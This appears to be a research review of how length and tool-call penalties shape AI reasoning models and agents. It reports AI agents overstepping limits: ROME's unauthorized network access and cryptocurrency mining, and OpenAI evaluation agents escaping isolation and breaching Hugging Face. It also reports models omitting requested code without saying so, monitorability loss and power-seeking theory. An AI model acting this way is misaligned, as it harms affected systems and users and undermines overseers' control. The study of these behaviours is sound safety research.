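Their most compressed model wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original Qwen3-4B. They made it by training the α = 0.4 version further with α = 0.6. According to brikdavies, this second round also dropped the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, and training collapsed after step 90. The released versions stop at step 80, and the coding test described below used step 60. Any side effects in the most compressed model could come partly from the missing KL penalty.

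### Shortcuts in proofreading and code

In the first test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model recited the text word by word, checking each word, and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%.

In half of the failures, or about 8 in every 100 attempts, the penalized model decided to go through the text by paragraph instead and reported no errors. These failures are enough to account for most of the drop. The model decided this at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan for the whole task as well as its wording. It could still use the slower method, and returned to it when asked to work step by step.

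The drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but still plausible explanation. The test also used only one text. It compared the penalized model with the original model instead of the α = 0 control, so some of the change could come from the mathematics training itself.

The shortcut probably would not have survived training on this task. At the penalty of 0.00005 per token used in the earlier examples, reciting 2,500 tokens lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.125. If reading by paragraph usually misses the error, reciting the text raises the success rate by far more than that. The model had learned to choose the shorter plan on mathematics, and it did the same on this task, where the tokens saved didn't make up for the added errors.

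The second test came from Aider's refactoring benchmark. The model receives the code for a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. It has to turn one method into a standalone function, update any calls to it, and return the complete code. The researchers sampled the most compressed model 50 times per task and compared it with the original model and the α = 0 control.

On two tasks, the compressed model's success rate dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class as far as the method before the one it had moved, but it often stopped there and left out all the later methods. None of those methods called the moved function, so none needed a change. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need an edit, performance fully recovered, so the model had not simply lost its place in the code.

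The researchers regard this as a mild form of laziness, because the model made every edit that mattered and skipped only the copying. That judgment is generous, since the user asked for complete, working code. A user who replaced the old file with the new one would lose the missing methods, and any other program that called them would fail. Omitting work the user asked for is also different from declining to gather something the task doesn't need.

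The reward helps explain the omission because it counts tokens in the final answer as well as the chain of thought, so copying unchanged code is penalized as much per token as reasoning. The training problems were in mathematics, where answers are short, so the model did not learn from them that some answers have to be long.

A second language model read the compressed model's reasoning and could not tell that the answer would be incomplete. The reasoning did not mention the decision to leave code out. In this case, checking the output would work much better, since a simple program could compare the method names in the old and new files.

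### Refusals and ordinary conversation

The researchers also gave the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, from a collection called SALAD-Bench. A language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal. The researchers expected the penalty to increase both terse refusal and full compliance, because those are the shortest ways to respond.

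Terse refusals became more common in all three models, and refusals with an explanation became less common. The calculated margins of error imply that, compared with training at α = 0, the terse share rose by about 8 percentage points for the DeepSeek model, 5 for Qwen3-4B and 3 for the Nvidia model. Compliance changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model.

The penalty thus changed how the models refused more than how often they refused. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* reported weaker refusals, but it tested different models and compression methods, so the two results don't contradict each other. The fraud and deception test alone cannot rule out that length pressure weakens refusals in other settings.

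Qwen3-4B trained at α = 0.4 scored almost the same as the α = 0 control on 100 single-message requests from WildBench, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model judged the final answers, without seeing the reasoning, for confident false statements, confusion, hostile or crude tone, and too much or too little information.

This rules out only large changes. If 10% of the control's answers had some fault, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 100 answers would be about 4 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 15% could easily go unnoticed.

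### The planted hint

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it states what the answer depended on. Researchers rarely know what an answer depended on, so Anthropic introduced a test that plants a cause. The version in Feron's study used about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and worked as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
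3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches from another option to the hinted one.
4. Among these, calculate the share in which the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

By this measure, faithfulness rose in both models the researchers trained, and it was higher with a stronger penalty and after more training steps. Across the saved versions, the gain was roughly proportional to how much training had shortened reasoning on a separate set of mathematics problems. Faithfulness also rose in the versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that Arora and Zanette had trained.

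The test counts every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, but some will happen by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In those cases the model has no reason to mention the hint, yet the test records its reasoning as unfaithful. If the penalty made chance switches rarer, measured faithfulness would rise without any change in how often the model acknowledges the hints it used.

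### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Arora and Zanette had used a similar test and reported that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful. They searched each chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and counted any mention of the hint as faithful. Feron and a co-author instead asked a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint.

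The difference matters when a model mentions the professor's opinion, says it should think for itself, but then argues for the professor's answer. The keyword search counts this as faithful, but the stricter test doesn't. An invented example with 100 switched answers before training and 100 after shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

| Content of the chain of thought | Before | After |
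|---|---|---|
| No mention of the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to decide independently | 40 | 15 |
| Gives the hint as a reason for the answer | 20 | 30 |
| Faithful if a mention is enough | 60 | 45 |
| Faithful only if the answer depends on the hint | 20 | 30 |

To check that the definition was responsible, the researchers used a keyword search to repeat Arora and Zanette's test on the same trained models. Their results matched the published ones within the margin of error for all but one version. Under the stricter definition, these models' faithfulness increased with the penalty across all types of hint.

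To reproduce the published figures, they also had to find the right position for the hint. How often the models mentioned the hint varied greatly depending on whether it was at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and its position affected the figures more than the choice between a keyword search and a language model. They put the hint in the middle for their own tests because this is more common in earlier work and made the models switch answers most often. Since the test keeps only switched answers, moving the hint also changes which questions it counts.

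The stricter definition is closer to what faithfulness means, because a model that mentions a hint and then denies using it has misstated the cause of its answer. But Arora and Zanette's measure still matters for oversight, because a person who reads in the model's reasoning that a professor favors A learns that the model noticed the hint, even if the model claims to have ignored it. If a penalty removes such mentions, readers get fewer warnings, although the model is more candid in those that remain.

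### Do shorter answers explain the gain?

Anthropic had earlier found that shorter chains of thought tended to be more faithful, so a length penalty might raise faithfulness simply by making the model produce more of the short responses it already gave. Feron and a co-author tested this on Qwen3-4B by sorting the switched answers by length. They then applied the original model's faithfulness rate at each length to the trained model's mix of lengths.

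An invented example with two length groups shows the calculation.

| | Share of short responses | Faithful if short | Faithful if long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Original rates, new lengths | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| Trained model | 80% | 39% | 19% | 35% |

In the example, faithfulness rises by 15 percentage points. The change in length accounts for 6 of them, and the other 9, or 60%, come from higher faithfulness at the same length. In the actual experiment, about 59% of the gain at the strongest penalty remained after adjusting for length. The researchers point out that this shows only that shorter answers could not have caused the whole gain, and does not prove that they caused the other 41%.

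They then asked each model about its switched answers. The model was shown the question and the chain of thought, and had to say whether the hint was a significant input into its choice. They also asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that always answering yes would give a model no advantage. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized models were more likely to say they had used it.

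This held even when the penalized model read reasoning that the original model had written. In that case, its admission can't reflect knowledge of its own earlier reasoning. The result suggests that the penalized model is more likely to attribute an answer to a hint, which may or may not make its own account more accurate.

The researchers could not explain the increase in faithfulness. They looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to faithfulness, but they could use the one they found only to steer the model toward mentioning hints, not away from it. Reading the mathematics solutions didn't help, because a correct solution to an ordinary problem contains no hidden influence to disclose. Their analysis of "wait" linked backtracking to faithfulness at equal length but did not identify a cause.

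The training problems contained no hints, which also limits what the result covers. If they had contained hints, a sentence crediting the professor would have used tokens without making the answer more accurate, and the penalty would have discouraged it. The study therefore shows that brevity learned on mathematics can coincide with more open reasoning about hints, but not that the model would remain open if the penalty applied to tasks where it can exploit a hint.

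### Length and monitorability

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's relevant behavior, such as reliance on a hint, from what the overseer can observe. A chain of thought can help with this even if it isn't fully faithful, as long as it contains enough clues. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as one of several reasons to expect monitorability to decline, because they encourage models to compress their reasoning. This is a prediction about length penalties, not a measurement of their effect.

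OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. Monitoring the chain of thought worked far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs, and most of the leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so.

Longer reasoning could help an overseer simply because it is more likely to include a revealing sentence. If each thousand tokens had a 10% chance of containing one, a 5,000-token chain would include at least one 41% of the time, and a 1,000-token chain only 10% of the time. Shortening the chain would reduce that chance less if the length penalty removed mostly repetition, because revealing sentences would then make up a larger share of what remained.

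However, like the comparison of L1 at two budgets, the connection between length and monitorability doesn't show what happens when a length penalty changes the model's usual behavior.

OpenAI also examined how monitorability changes with larger reinforcement learning runs and found that it did not fall materially on average in two such runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1. But on some tasks that the models could solve with little reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability dropped. One of these tasks used GPQA questions with a hint that gave away the answer, much like the MMLU test in which Feron and the co-author found an increase in faithfulness. Shorter reasoning may have hidden the influence of the hint, or the models may have come to rely less on written reasoning for these questions, which would lower both length and monitorability.

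A length penalty can remove information from the chain of thought but leave it in the response, as an example from Arora and Zanette shows. They asked a model how many more euros than pounds a traveler would receive for 150 dollars in each currency. With α = 0.2, the model converted both amounts and subtracted them in its reasoning, then repeated the calculation in its answer. With α = 0.4, its reasoning listed the three steps without any numbers, and the arithmetic appeared only in the answer. The user could still check the calculation, but an overseer who read only the chain of thought could not. If an agent's next output is an action, the chain of thought could be the overseer's last chance to notice a mistake before it takes effect.

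The results on hints and monitorability may also apply to different ranges of length. In Feron's study, every version of Qwen3-4B was most faithful in the same middle range of response lengths. A moderate penalty would move long responses toward this range, while a stronger one could push them below it. The researchers did not manage to shorten the reasoning enough to test this without damaging the model's abilities, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

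## Does a price on tokens reach an agent's actions?

Most of the training tasks so far end when the model writes an answer. An agent is a model that also acts, by making tool calls. It writes a command, a search query or a request to another service, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. One task can take dozens of calls, and some of them change files, accounts or running programs outside the conversation.

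### What an objective can count

Developers can charge an agent for several quantities, and each leaves something out.

| Quantity | What raises it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Reasoning, commands and the final answer | Text that tools return, and the effects of a command |
| Tool calls | Each request, large or small | Reasoning between calls, and how much one call does |
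| Turns | Each round of writing and waiting for results | Additional calls in the same round |
| Elapsed time | Long reasoning and slow tools | Parallel work, and programs still running afterward |
| Money | Model use, paid services and rented machines | Anything the developer doesn't pay for |

Text returned by a tool often doesn't count as the model's output. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent model called ROME. It defines the model's action as the text it generates up to a tool call, and treats the result as part of the state from which the model continues. A length penalty that follows this division counts a 30-token query but not the 5,000-token page it returns.

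The developer still pays for that page. As Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO*, returned text stays in the model's context, and the model processes it again on every later turn. If ten turns remain, a 5,000-token page adds 50,000 tokens of processing, though software can reuse some of that computation.

The gap between an action's token penalty and its real-world effect can be much wider. Suppose a 20-token command starts a program on a hundred rented machines and leaves it running for a week. At the earlier examples' penalty of 0.00005 per token, the command lowers the reward by 0.001. Reciting the whole text in the earlier proofreading test would lower it by 125 times as much.

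A per-token penalty does apply to the text an agent writes before it acts. An agent that has to find the machines, work out how to use them and recover from failed attempts might write 4,000 tokens in the process, which would reduce its reward by 0.2. The penalty therefore discourages long, improvised projects much more than short commands that the model already knows.

A penalty on tokens can also encourage tool use. If a 50-token search replaces 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the penalty favors the search, because it doesn't count the text the search returns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that the strongest models thought longer before acting and made fewer tool calls, over 70% of which succeeded, while weaker models tended to think briefly and call tools often. This comparison doesn't show that longer thinking caused the difference. If longer thinking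 was the cause, a penalty that shortened it could lead to more tool calls and a lower success rate.

### Charging for each call

Developers can charge for calls directly. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization (OTC-PO), which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls. In the version for GRPO, *m* is the number of calls in the current attempt, and *n* is the lowest number with which any attempt at the question has succeeded so far. Simplified, the factor is:

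sin(πm/(m + n)) if n is at least 1

cos(πm/(2m + c)) if n is 0

Here c is the maximum number of calls, which was 4 in the search experiments. If the best successful attempt used one call, a correct answer earns 1 with one call, 0.87 with two and 0.71 with three. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of calls. When Wang and colleagues added the call term to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls even when its answers were wrong.

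The second call lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.13, a large penalty, equal to that for about 2,700 tokens in the earlier examples. If one call gives the right answer 60% of the time, a second must raise that to 69% to keep the expected reward the same. Above a success rate of 87%, a second call lowers the expected reward even if it makes every answer correct.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search engine and compared them with models trained by Search-R1, an existing method that rewards only correct answers. The table gives accuracy and average search calls per question for the two training question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and for 2Wiki, which was not used in training. Many questions in HotpotQA and 2Wiki require facts from more than one source.

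| Model, algorithm and test | Search-R1 | OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO, Natural Questions | 44.9%, 3.28 calls | 44.6%, 1.04 calls |
| 7B, PPO, HotpotQA | 38.0%, 3.74 calls | 38.3%, 1.46 calls |
| 7B, PPO, 2Wiki | 32.6%, 4.12 calls | 36.3%, 1.87 calls |
| 7B, GRPO, 2Wiki | 34.0%, 2.52 calls | 31.1%, 0.94 calls |
| 3B, PPO, Natural Questions | 40.3%, 1.74 calls | 35.5%, 1.01 calls |
| 3B, GRPO, Natural Questions | 40.4%, 1.43 calls | 44.4%, 1.01 calls |

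The largest cut in calls, 68% in the first row, barely reduced accuracy. The smaller model lost nearly five percentage points under PPO but gained four under GRPO, so the effect on accuracy depends on more than the number of calls. On 2Wiki, the 7B model improved when it still made nearly two calls per question and got worse when it averaged fewer than one. These results come from different algorithms, but they fit the idea that a question needing two facts often needs two searches.

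The call penalty may not account for the whole reduction, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to use the search engine only when necessary.

In a similar experiment, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could run Python code. The penalty cut its average number of code calls per problem on AIME 2024 from 2.1 to 0.7, and accuracy stayed at 36.7%. On AIME 2025, the average fell from 2.1 to 0.8, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

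### Which calls disappear

Many of an agent's tool calls are redundant. Ye and colleagues examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools. They found that 82.8% of the attempts contained at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighboring one, and that such calls made up 68.0% of the total. The rate was similar for the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models.

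Wasted calls most often returned nothing new and relevant. These included aimless searches, rechecks of a confirmed result, and single lookups that the agent split into several. Exact or near repeats of an earlier call were less common but more closely associated with wrong answers, partly because an agent caught in a loop can use up its calls before it answers. These judgments depend on seeing the whole attempt, so a search that found nothing may look removable even if it was sensible at the time.

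The OTC-PO results show that the trained models dropped both redundant and useful calls. On 86.2% of Natural Questions, the 7B model trained with PPO got the same result as Search-R1 with fewer calls. On 6.9%, Search-R1 was right and the penalized model was wrong, and on 6.5% the reverse was true. Two separately trained models would disagree on some questions anyway, so missing searches probably explain only part of the 6.9%. For the 3B model, the losses (7.7%) clearly outnumbered the gains (4.6%), which suggests that it skipped searches it needed.

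A call penalty can also make a model stop using tools altogether. Ye and colleagues report that, partway through training, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward collapsed toward making no calls. They describe two ways this can happen. The reward may credit the agent for making fewer calls even if it never gathers the evidence it needs. Collapse can also occur once every attempt at a question makes the same number of calls, because the penalty then no longer distinguishes between attempts.

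Ye and colleagues also object to rewards that measure efficiency against the model's own attempts, as OTC-PO does, because the standard moves as the model changes. Suppose a question normally takes one search, but one attempt guesses correctly without searching. The minimum *n* drops to 0, and a correct answer that used a search now earns 0.87 instead of 1. In the version of OTC-PO that Wang and colleagues used, *n* can fall in later rounds but never rise, so one lucky guess lowers it permanently.

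*CARE-PO* fixes the standard before training. For each task, another model reduces a successful attempt to its essential steps, which gives a call budget and a checklist of evidence. A correct answer then earns:

R = 1 + 0.5·tanh(γ(1 − u)), where u = calls/budget + share of the evidence missing

A repeated call counts twice, and γ sets how steeply the reward changes with the total count. A wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than a correct answer. With γ = 1 and all the evidence found, an agent with a budget of three calls earns 1 for using three and 0.62 for using six. With a budget of ten, going three calls over lowers the reward only to 0.85.

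An agent that answers correctly without making any calls has collected none of the evidence, so its u is 1 and its reward is 1. If it collected all the evidence in two calls out of a budget of three, its reward would be 1.16. The reward therefore preserves the incentive to make needed searches, but it can also favor searching for a fact the model already knows.

Ye and colleagues put a low or high effort tag in the prompt and penalized each call more heavily under the low tag. They tested both settings on models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On GAIA, the success rate rose and the number of calls fell in five of the six combinations of model and setting, and the sixth matched the original success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions that require several facts, the 4B and 27B models kept or improved their success rates with fewer calls, but the 9B model lost accuracy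 at both settings. The number of calls stayed well above zero in every run.

### Narrower penalties and unpriced changes

Some rewards penalize only calls above an allowance. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets the allowance at one and a half times the number of calls in a reference solution, so a task with a four-call solution allows six. It counts three simultaneous calls as three, whereas a penalty per turn would count them as one. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a simpler rule with the same upper limit for every question. Neither rule penalizes unnecessary calls within the allowance. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that software that enforces a limit by stopping the agent can also cut off valid attempts at long tasks.

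*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead bases part of the reward on whether each call was needed. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judges this from the question, the kind of tool and the input. Each call it labels unnecessary lowers the reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. This is the only one of these designs in which the reward is based on the purpose of individual calls, and it depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge could label a short command with a hidden side effect as necessary if the command's stated purpose fits the question.

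*AuTAgent* (2026) studies questions about audio and gives no reward for using a tool when the model would have answered correctly without one. The resulting agent averaged 1.30 tool calls. Rewarding every correct answer equally led to 1.62 calls and lower accuracy, so rewarding correctness alone left redundant calls in place.

The savings can be small when a model already calls tools sparingly. In *R²* (2026), a model that could use tools to examine images averaged 1.17 calls before training and 0.99 after training with efficiency terms. Its accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.1%, but training with ordinary GRPO reached 68.0%, so the efficiency terms mainly reduced the calls. For 20% to 68% of the questions, depending on the test, most models already answered correctly and the tool made no difference.

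Training can change how often a model uses tools even without a penalty on calls. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes how GRPO can discourage tool use. When attempts without tools succeed and attempts with tools fail, the tool calls get a negative advantage. When every attempt fails, nothing gets reinforced, so the model doesn't learn to use the tool better. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, by contrast, the share of attempts containing a call rose from about 20% to 100% under a bonus for successful tool use, with only marginal gains in accuracy. A change in the number of calls is therefore weak evidence of a call penalty, just as short reasoning is weak evidence of a length penalty.

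All of these experiments measure the use of search, code execution or image tools on questions with known answers. They test whether a penalty removes calls that return little useful information, but not whether it removes calls that give the agent lasting access or resources. A per-call penalty is also the same for a script that fetches one page as for a script that fetches a thousand, so an agent can do more without incurring a larger penalty.

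### Parallel agents

An agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of a model that run in parallel. Developers must then decide whether to count all the work or only the time until the last subagent finishes.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures the critical path, which is the main agent's steps plus the steps of the longest subagent branch in each parallel group. Suppose the main agent takes five steps, one of which launches three subagents that take 10, 8 and 6 steps. The agents take 29 steps in all, but the critical path is 15. If the main agent launches seven more subagents in the same step and each takes ten steps, the total rises to 99 and the critical path stays at 15.

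A reward that penalized only the critical path would not penalize those seven subagents. They might even look like an improvement, because they raise the ratio of total work to critical path, a simple measure of the speedup from working in parallel, from 1.9 to 6.6. The paper warns that redundant subagents can inflate speedup, so it reports speedup alongside answer quality and total tokens. It uses these quantities only as measurements, and its training reward depends on the final result, so it penalizes neither the critical path nor the total.

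Elapsed time has the same weakness. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of agents, estimates the time saved by working in parallel by comparing a task's actual duration with the combined duration of every model and tool call. It also reports the average number of subagents running at once, with the caution that a high number does not by itself mean the parallel work was effective.

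A penalty on the total tokens of all agents would include the tokens that extra subagents use. A penalty on the main agent's tokens alone would encourage delegation, because the main agent can hand off a long calculation in a few dozen tokens and the penalty doesn't count the tokens that subagents use to do it.

### Access and computing power that no task called for

While training the agent ROME, the Alibaba team found that it had set up unauthorized network access and used the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. According to *Let It Flow*, neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

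The ROME paper discloses no explicit length penalty. In reinforcement learning, an attempt earned a reward only if it passed all the tests. In the final version of the method, the reward credited to each tool call is multiplied by a discount factor once for every call that follows it. With a factor of 0.95, chosen here for illustration, a call followed by 20 others would get about 36% of the final reward. The developers say this indirectly favors shorter attempts. They also removed verbose reasoning and redundant calls from the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning.

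This discount only weakly discourages actions unrelated to the task. Every call in a successful attempt still gets a positive weight, so training makes even an irrelevant call somewhat more likely. The paper doesn't report the discount factor or whether the runs with unauthorized actions used it, so we can't tell whether the discount failed to prevent the mining or wasn't applied.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger incident. In July, models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and, by OpenAI's account, compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and also describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs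 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached other companies' customers, including a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the July actions as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation tasks. The agents used their unauthorized access to pursue their assigned goal, whereas ROME's mining had no apparent connection to its tasks.

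The report also describes earlier training runs in May in which agents obtained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not mention a length penalty or a per-step penalty in its account of those runs. The July incident happened during evaluations, which measure a model without updating its weights, so a penalty could have influenced the agents' behavior only through earlier training. Neither incident is evidence for or against length penalties. Getting such evidence would require comparing how often agents trained with and without a penalty take actions like these on the same tasks.

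One detail from May shows where common length penalties would have little effect. OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a task that was impossible without internet access, and the agent reasoned at length about how to get around the restriction. A correctness-gated penalty would not have penalized that reasoning, because the attempt could not succeed as intended. A penalty that shrinks as the solve rate falls would have been close to its minimum. Neither design distinguishes a task the agent lacks the access to complete from any other very hard task.

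## Do the suppressed behaviors resemble acquiring resources or options?

A length penalty could discourage side acquisition directly, by penalizing the tokens an agent uses to acquire something, and it might also do so indirectly, by training away reasoning habits that resemble acquisition. The direct effect depends on how many tokens the acquisition takes and when it brings a benefit. The indirect effect depends on how close the resemblance is, and judging that requires a more exact definition of side acquisition.

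### Four tests for side acquisition

An action is side acquisition if it passes four tests:

1. Surplus: the agent could complete the present task just as well without it.
2. Usable: it gives the agent something that could serve a later purpose.
3. Lasting: the gain outlives the step that produced it and, in clear cases, the whole episode, which is one complete attempt at a task with all its tool calls.
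4. Costly: the agent gives something up for it now, such as tokens, time or money.

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a date in a file. The agent corrects it, then creates and saves an access key to the user's cloud account. Creating and saving the key passes all four tests. If the agent had needed the key to open the file and had deleted the key afterward, the key would have been neither surplus nor lasting.

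Spending effort distinguishes acquiring something from merely having it. An agent that spends effort on getting permissions shows at least a habit of doing so, whereas we learn nothing about an agent from its having broad permissions that a user gave it at the start.

The definition doesn't cover every harmful action. ROME's cryptocurrency mining fits it if the agent could have used the proceeds later. The Hugging Face breach was serious but fits less clearly because, by OpenAI's account, the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks.

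### Power as the value an agent could attain

Testing whether a behavior resembles acquiring resources or options requires a measure of how useful a gain is when the agent's future goals are unknown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measures it by the average value an agent could attain across many goals.

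Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model with a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state a number. The optimal value V\* is the highest total reward an agent can collect from a state *s*, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The definition of power is:

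POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end stays there forever and gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the larger reward, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. Each new option adds power, but less than the one before it.

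Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose one door leads to a single final state and another to a choice of two. Whenever the first door is better, swapping its reward with the higher of the two behind the second door makes the second door better. So the second door is better at least as often as the first, and with random rewards it is better two thirds of the time. Shutdown resembles a final state with no further options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

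This result supports instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation. But the theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that always chooses optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They also define "most" by counting every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose.

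Even within the theory, the action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This is possible because power measures how much an agent could gain on average, regardless of how often the action is best. For example, a spare tool that takes 1 minute to carry to each job and saves 10 minutes on one job in three saves about 2.33 minutes per job on average, but carrying it wastes time on the other two jobs.

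Unlike this average over goals, a training reward scores only one task. Saving an access key at the end of an episode raises the agent's power but adds nothing to that episode's reward. The theorems therefore give no direct reason to expect an agent to acquire resources or options its task doesn't need when nothing carries over from one training episode to the next.

They also leave out any penalty for getting an option, unless it is built into the states. In the small example, suppose an agent already has one option with a random reward between 0 and 1 and can get a second by accepting a penalty *p*. With both rewards known, getting the second is worthwhile if its reward exceeds the first by more than *p*, which happens with probability (1 − p)²/2. With no penalty, that probability is 50%. At the penalty of 0.00005 per token used in the earlier examples, a 20-token command reduces the reward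 by 0.001, and the probability is still 49.9%. A 4,000-token effort reduces the reward by 0.2, and the probability falls to 32%.

### Comparing the behaviors

The next table applies the four tests to the behaviors that length penalties make rarer, to long thinking as a whole, and to the saved access key.

| Behavior | Surplus to the task? | Usable for a later purpose? | Lasts beyond the episode? | Costs tokens? |
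|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Digression | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Exploration | Sometimes | Mostly within the task | Not normally | Yes |
| Verification | Sometimes | Only within the task | Not normally | Yes |
| Backtracking | Sometimes | No, it uses an existing option | No | Yes |
| Long thinking | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Saving an unneeded access key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few |

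Repetition and digression are the most clearly wasteful behaviors and the least like acquiring resources or options. Stating a result twice gives the model nothing new to use. A digression could in principle produce a useful fact, but the digressions in the response about 1 plus 1, such as the one on Boolean algebra, covered things the model already knew.

Of the suppressed behaviors, exploration most resembles acquiring resources or options. A model that thinks of a second approach to a problem has two options instead of one, as in the small example. But these are options for solving that problem, and they normally disappear when the software clears the context, the text the model can read while it works.

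Some systems weaken that boundary. DeepSeek-V4 keeps its reasoning for a whole conversation when tools are in use, and many agents can save notes to a file. A method the model finds while exploring then remains available for the user's next request. An agent can also explore by acting, for example by listing which machines it can reach. If it finds a password along the way and writes it down, it has acquired a resource.

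Verification gives the model information about whether an answer is right, so it can replace a wrong one. That information has little value once the task is over. Backtracking uses an option the model already has, because the earlier text stays in the context automatically. An agent that copies a file before editing it does create an option to go back, but the copy serves the task, and the agent can delete it at the end.

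Long thinking resembles resource acquisition in that it uses computing time, but it doesn't give the model control over more of it. A model that writes 20,000 tokens has no greater claim on the processors afterward, and under a fixed budget it has less computing time left. By contrast, an agent would gain control over future computing by starting a program that keeps running after the task or by obtaining a larger quota.

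The suppressed behaviors therefore resemble side acquisition only in that they consume resources and, in part, in that they exceed what the task needs. A length penalty targets these two features because it penalizes tokens, and training removes the ones that add too little to the graded result. Side acquisition is a concern because the gain is usable and lasting. None of the suppressed behaviors normally has both properties, and a token count measures neither.

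### Could brevity become a general habit of restraint?

Although the overlap is limited, length penalties could still discourage acquiring resources or options through generalization. Training with a length penalty removes steps that add less reward than the penalty for their length subtracts. A model might learn from this to do only what a task needs, and apply that habit to actions as well as words. As an agent, it would then pass up access that the task doesn't require, even if getting it took very few tokens.

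Some findings support the middle step. Brevity learned in one domain spread to other domains and to tool use, and the penalized model in the proofreading test chose a shorter plan before it started. So a length penalty can affect how a model chooses to do a task.

But the same model chose a plan that missed the error, and another model left out code the user had asked for. A habit of writing less easily explains both mistakes, which a habit of doing only what is needed would have avoided. The two habits should also lead to different choices about permissions, such as between access to one folder and access to a whole drive.

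| Choice | Habit of doing only what is needed | Habit of writing less |
|---|---|---|
| Both requests are equally long | One folder | No preference |
| The request for the whole drive is shorter | One folder | Whole drive |
| The request for one folder is shorter | One folder | One folder |

Requesting broad access often takes fewer words, because one blanket permission can replace several specific ones. A model that has learned only to write less would then take more access than it needs.

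Agents already tend to choose tools with more privilege than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests agents on tasks that they can complete with either a lower- or a higher-privilege tool, and finds that they often choose the higher-privilege tool or switch to it after a temporary failure. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of unnecessary privilege, finds that one cause is that a model may treat a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it. Choosing such a tool isn't always side acquisition, since the extra authority may end with the call, but that authority is surplus and easy to measure.

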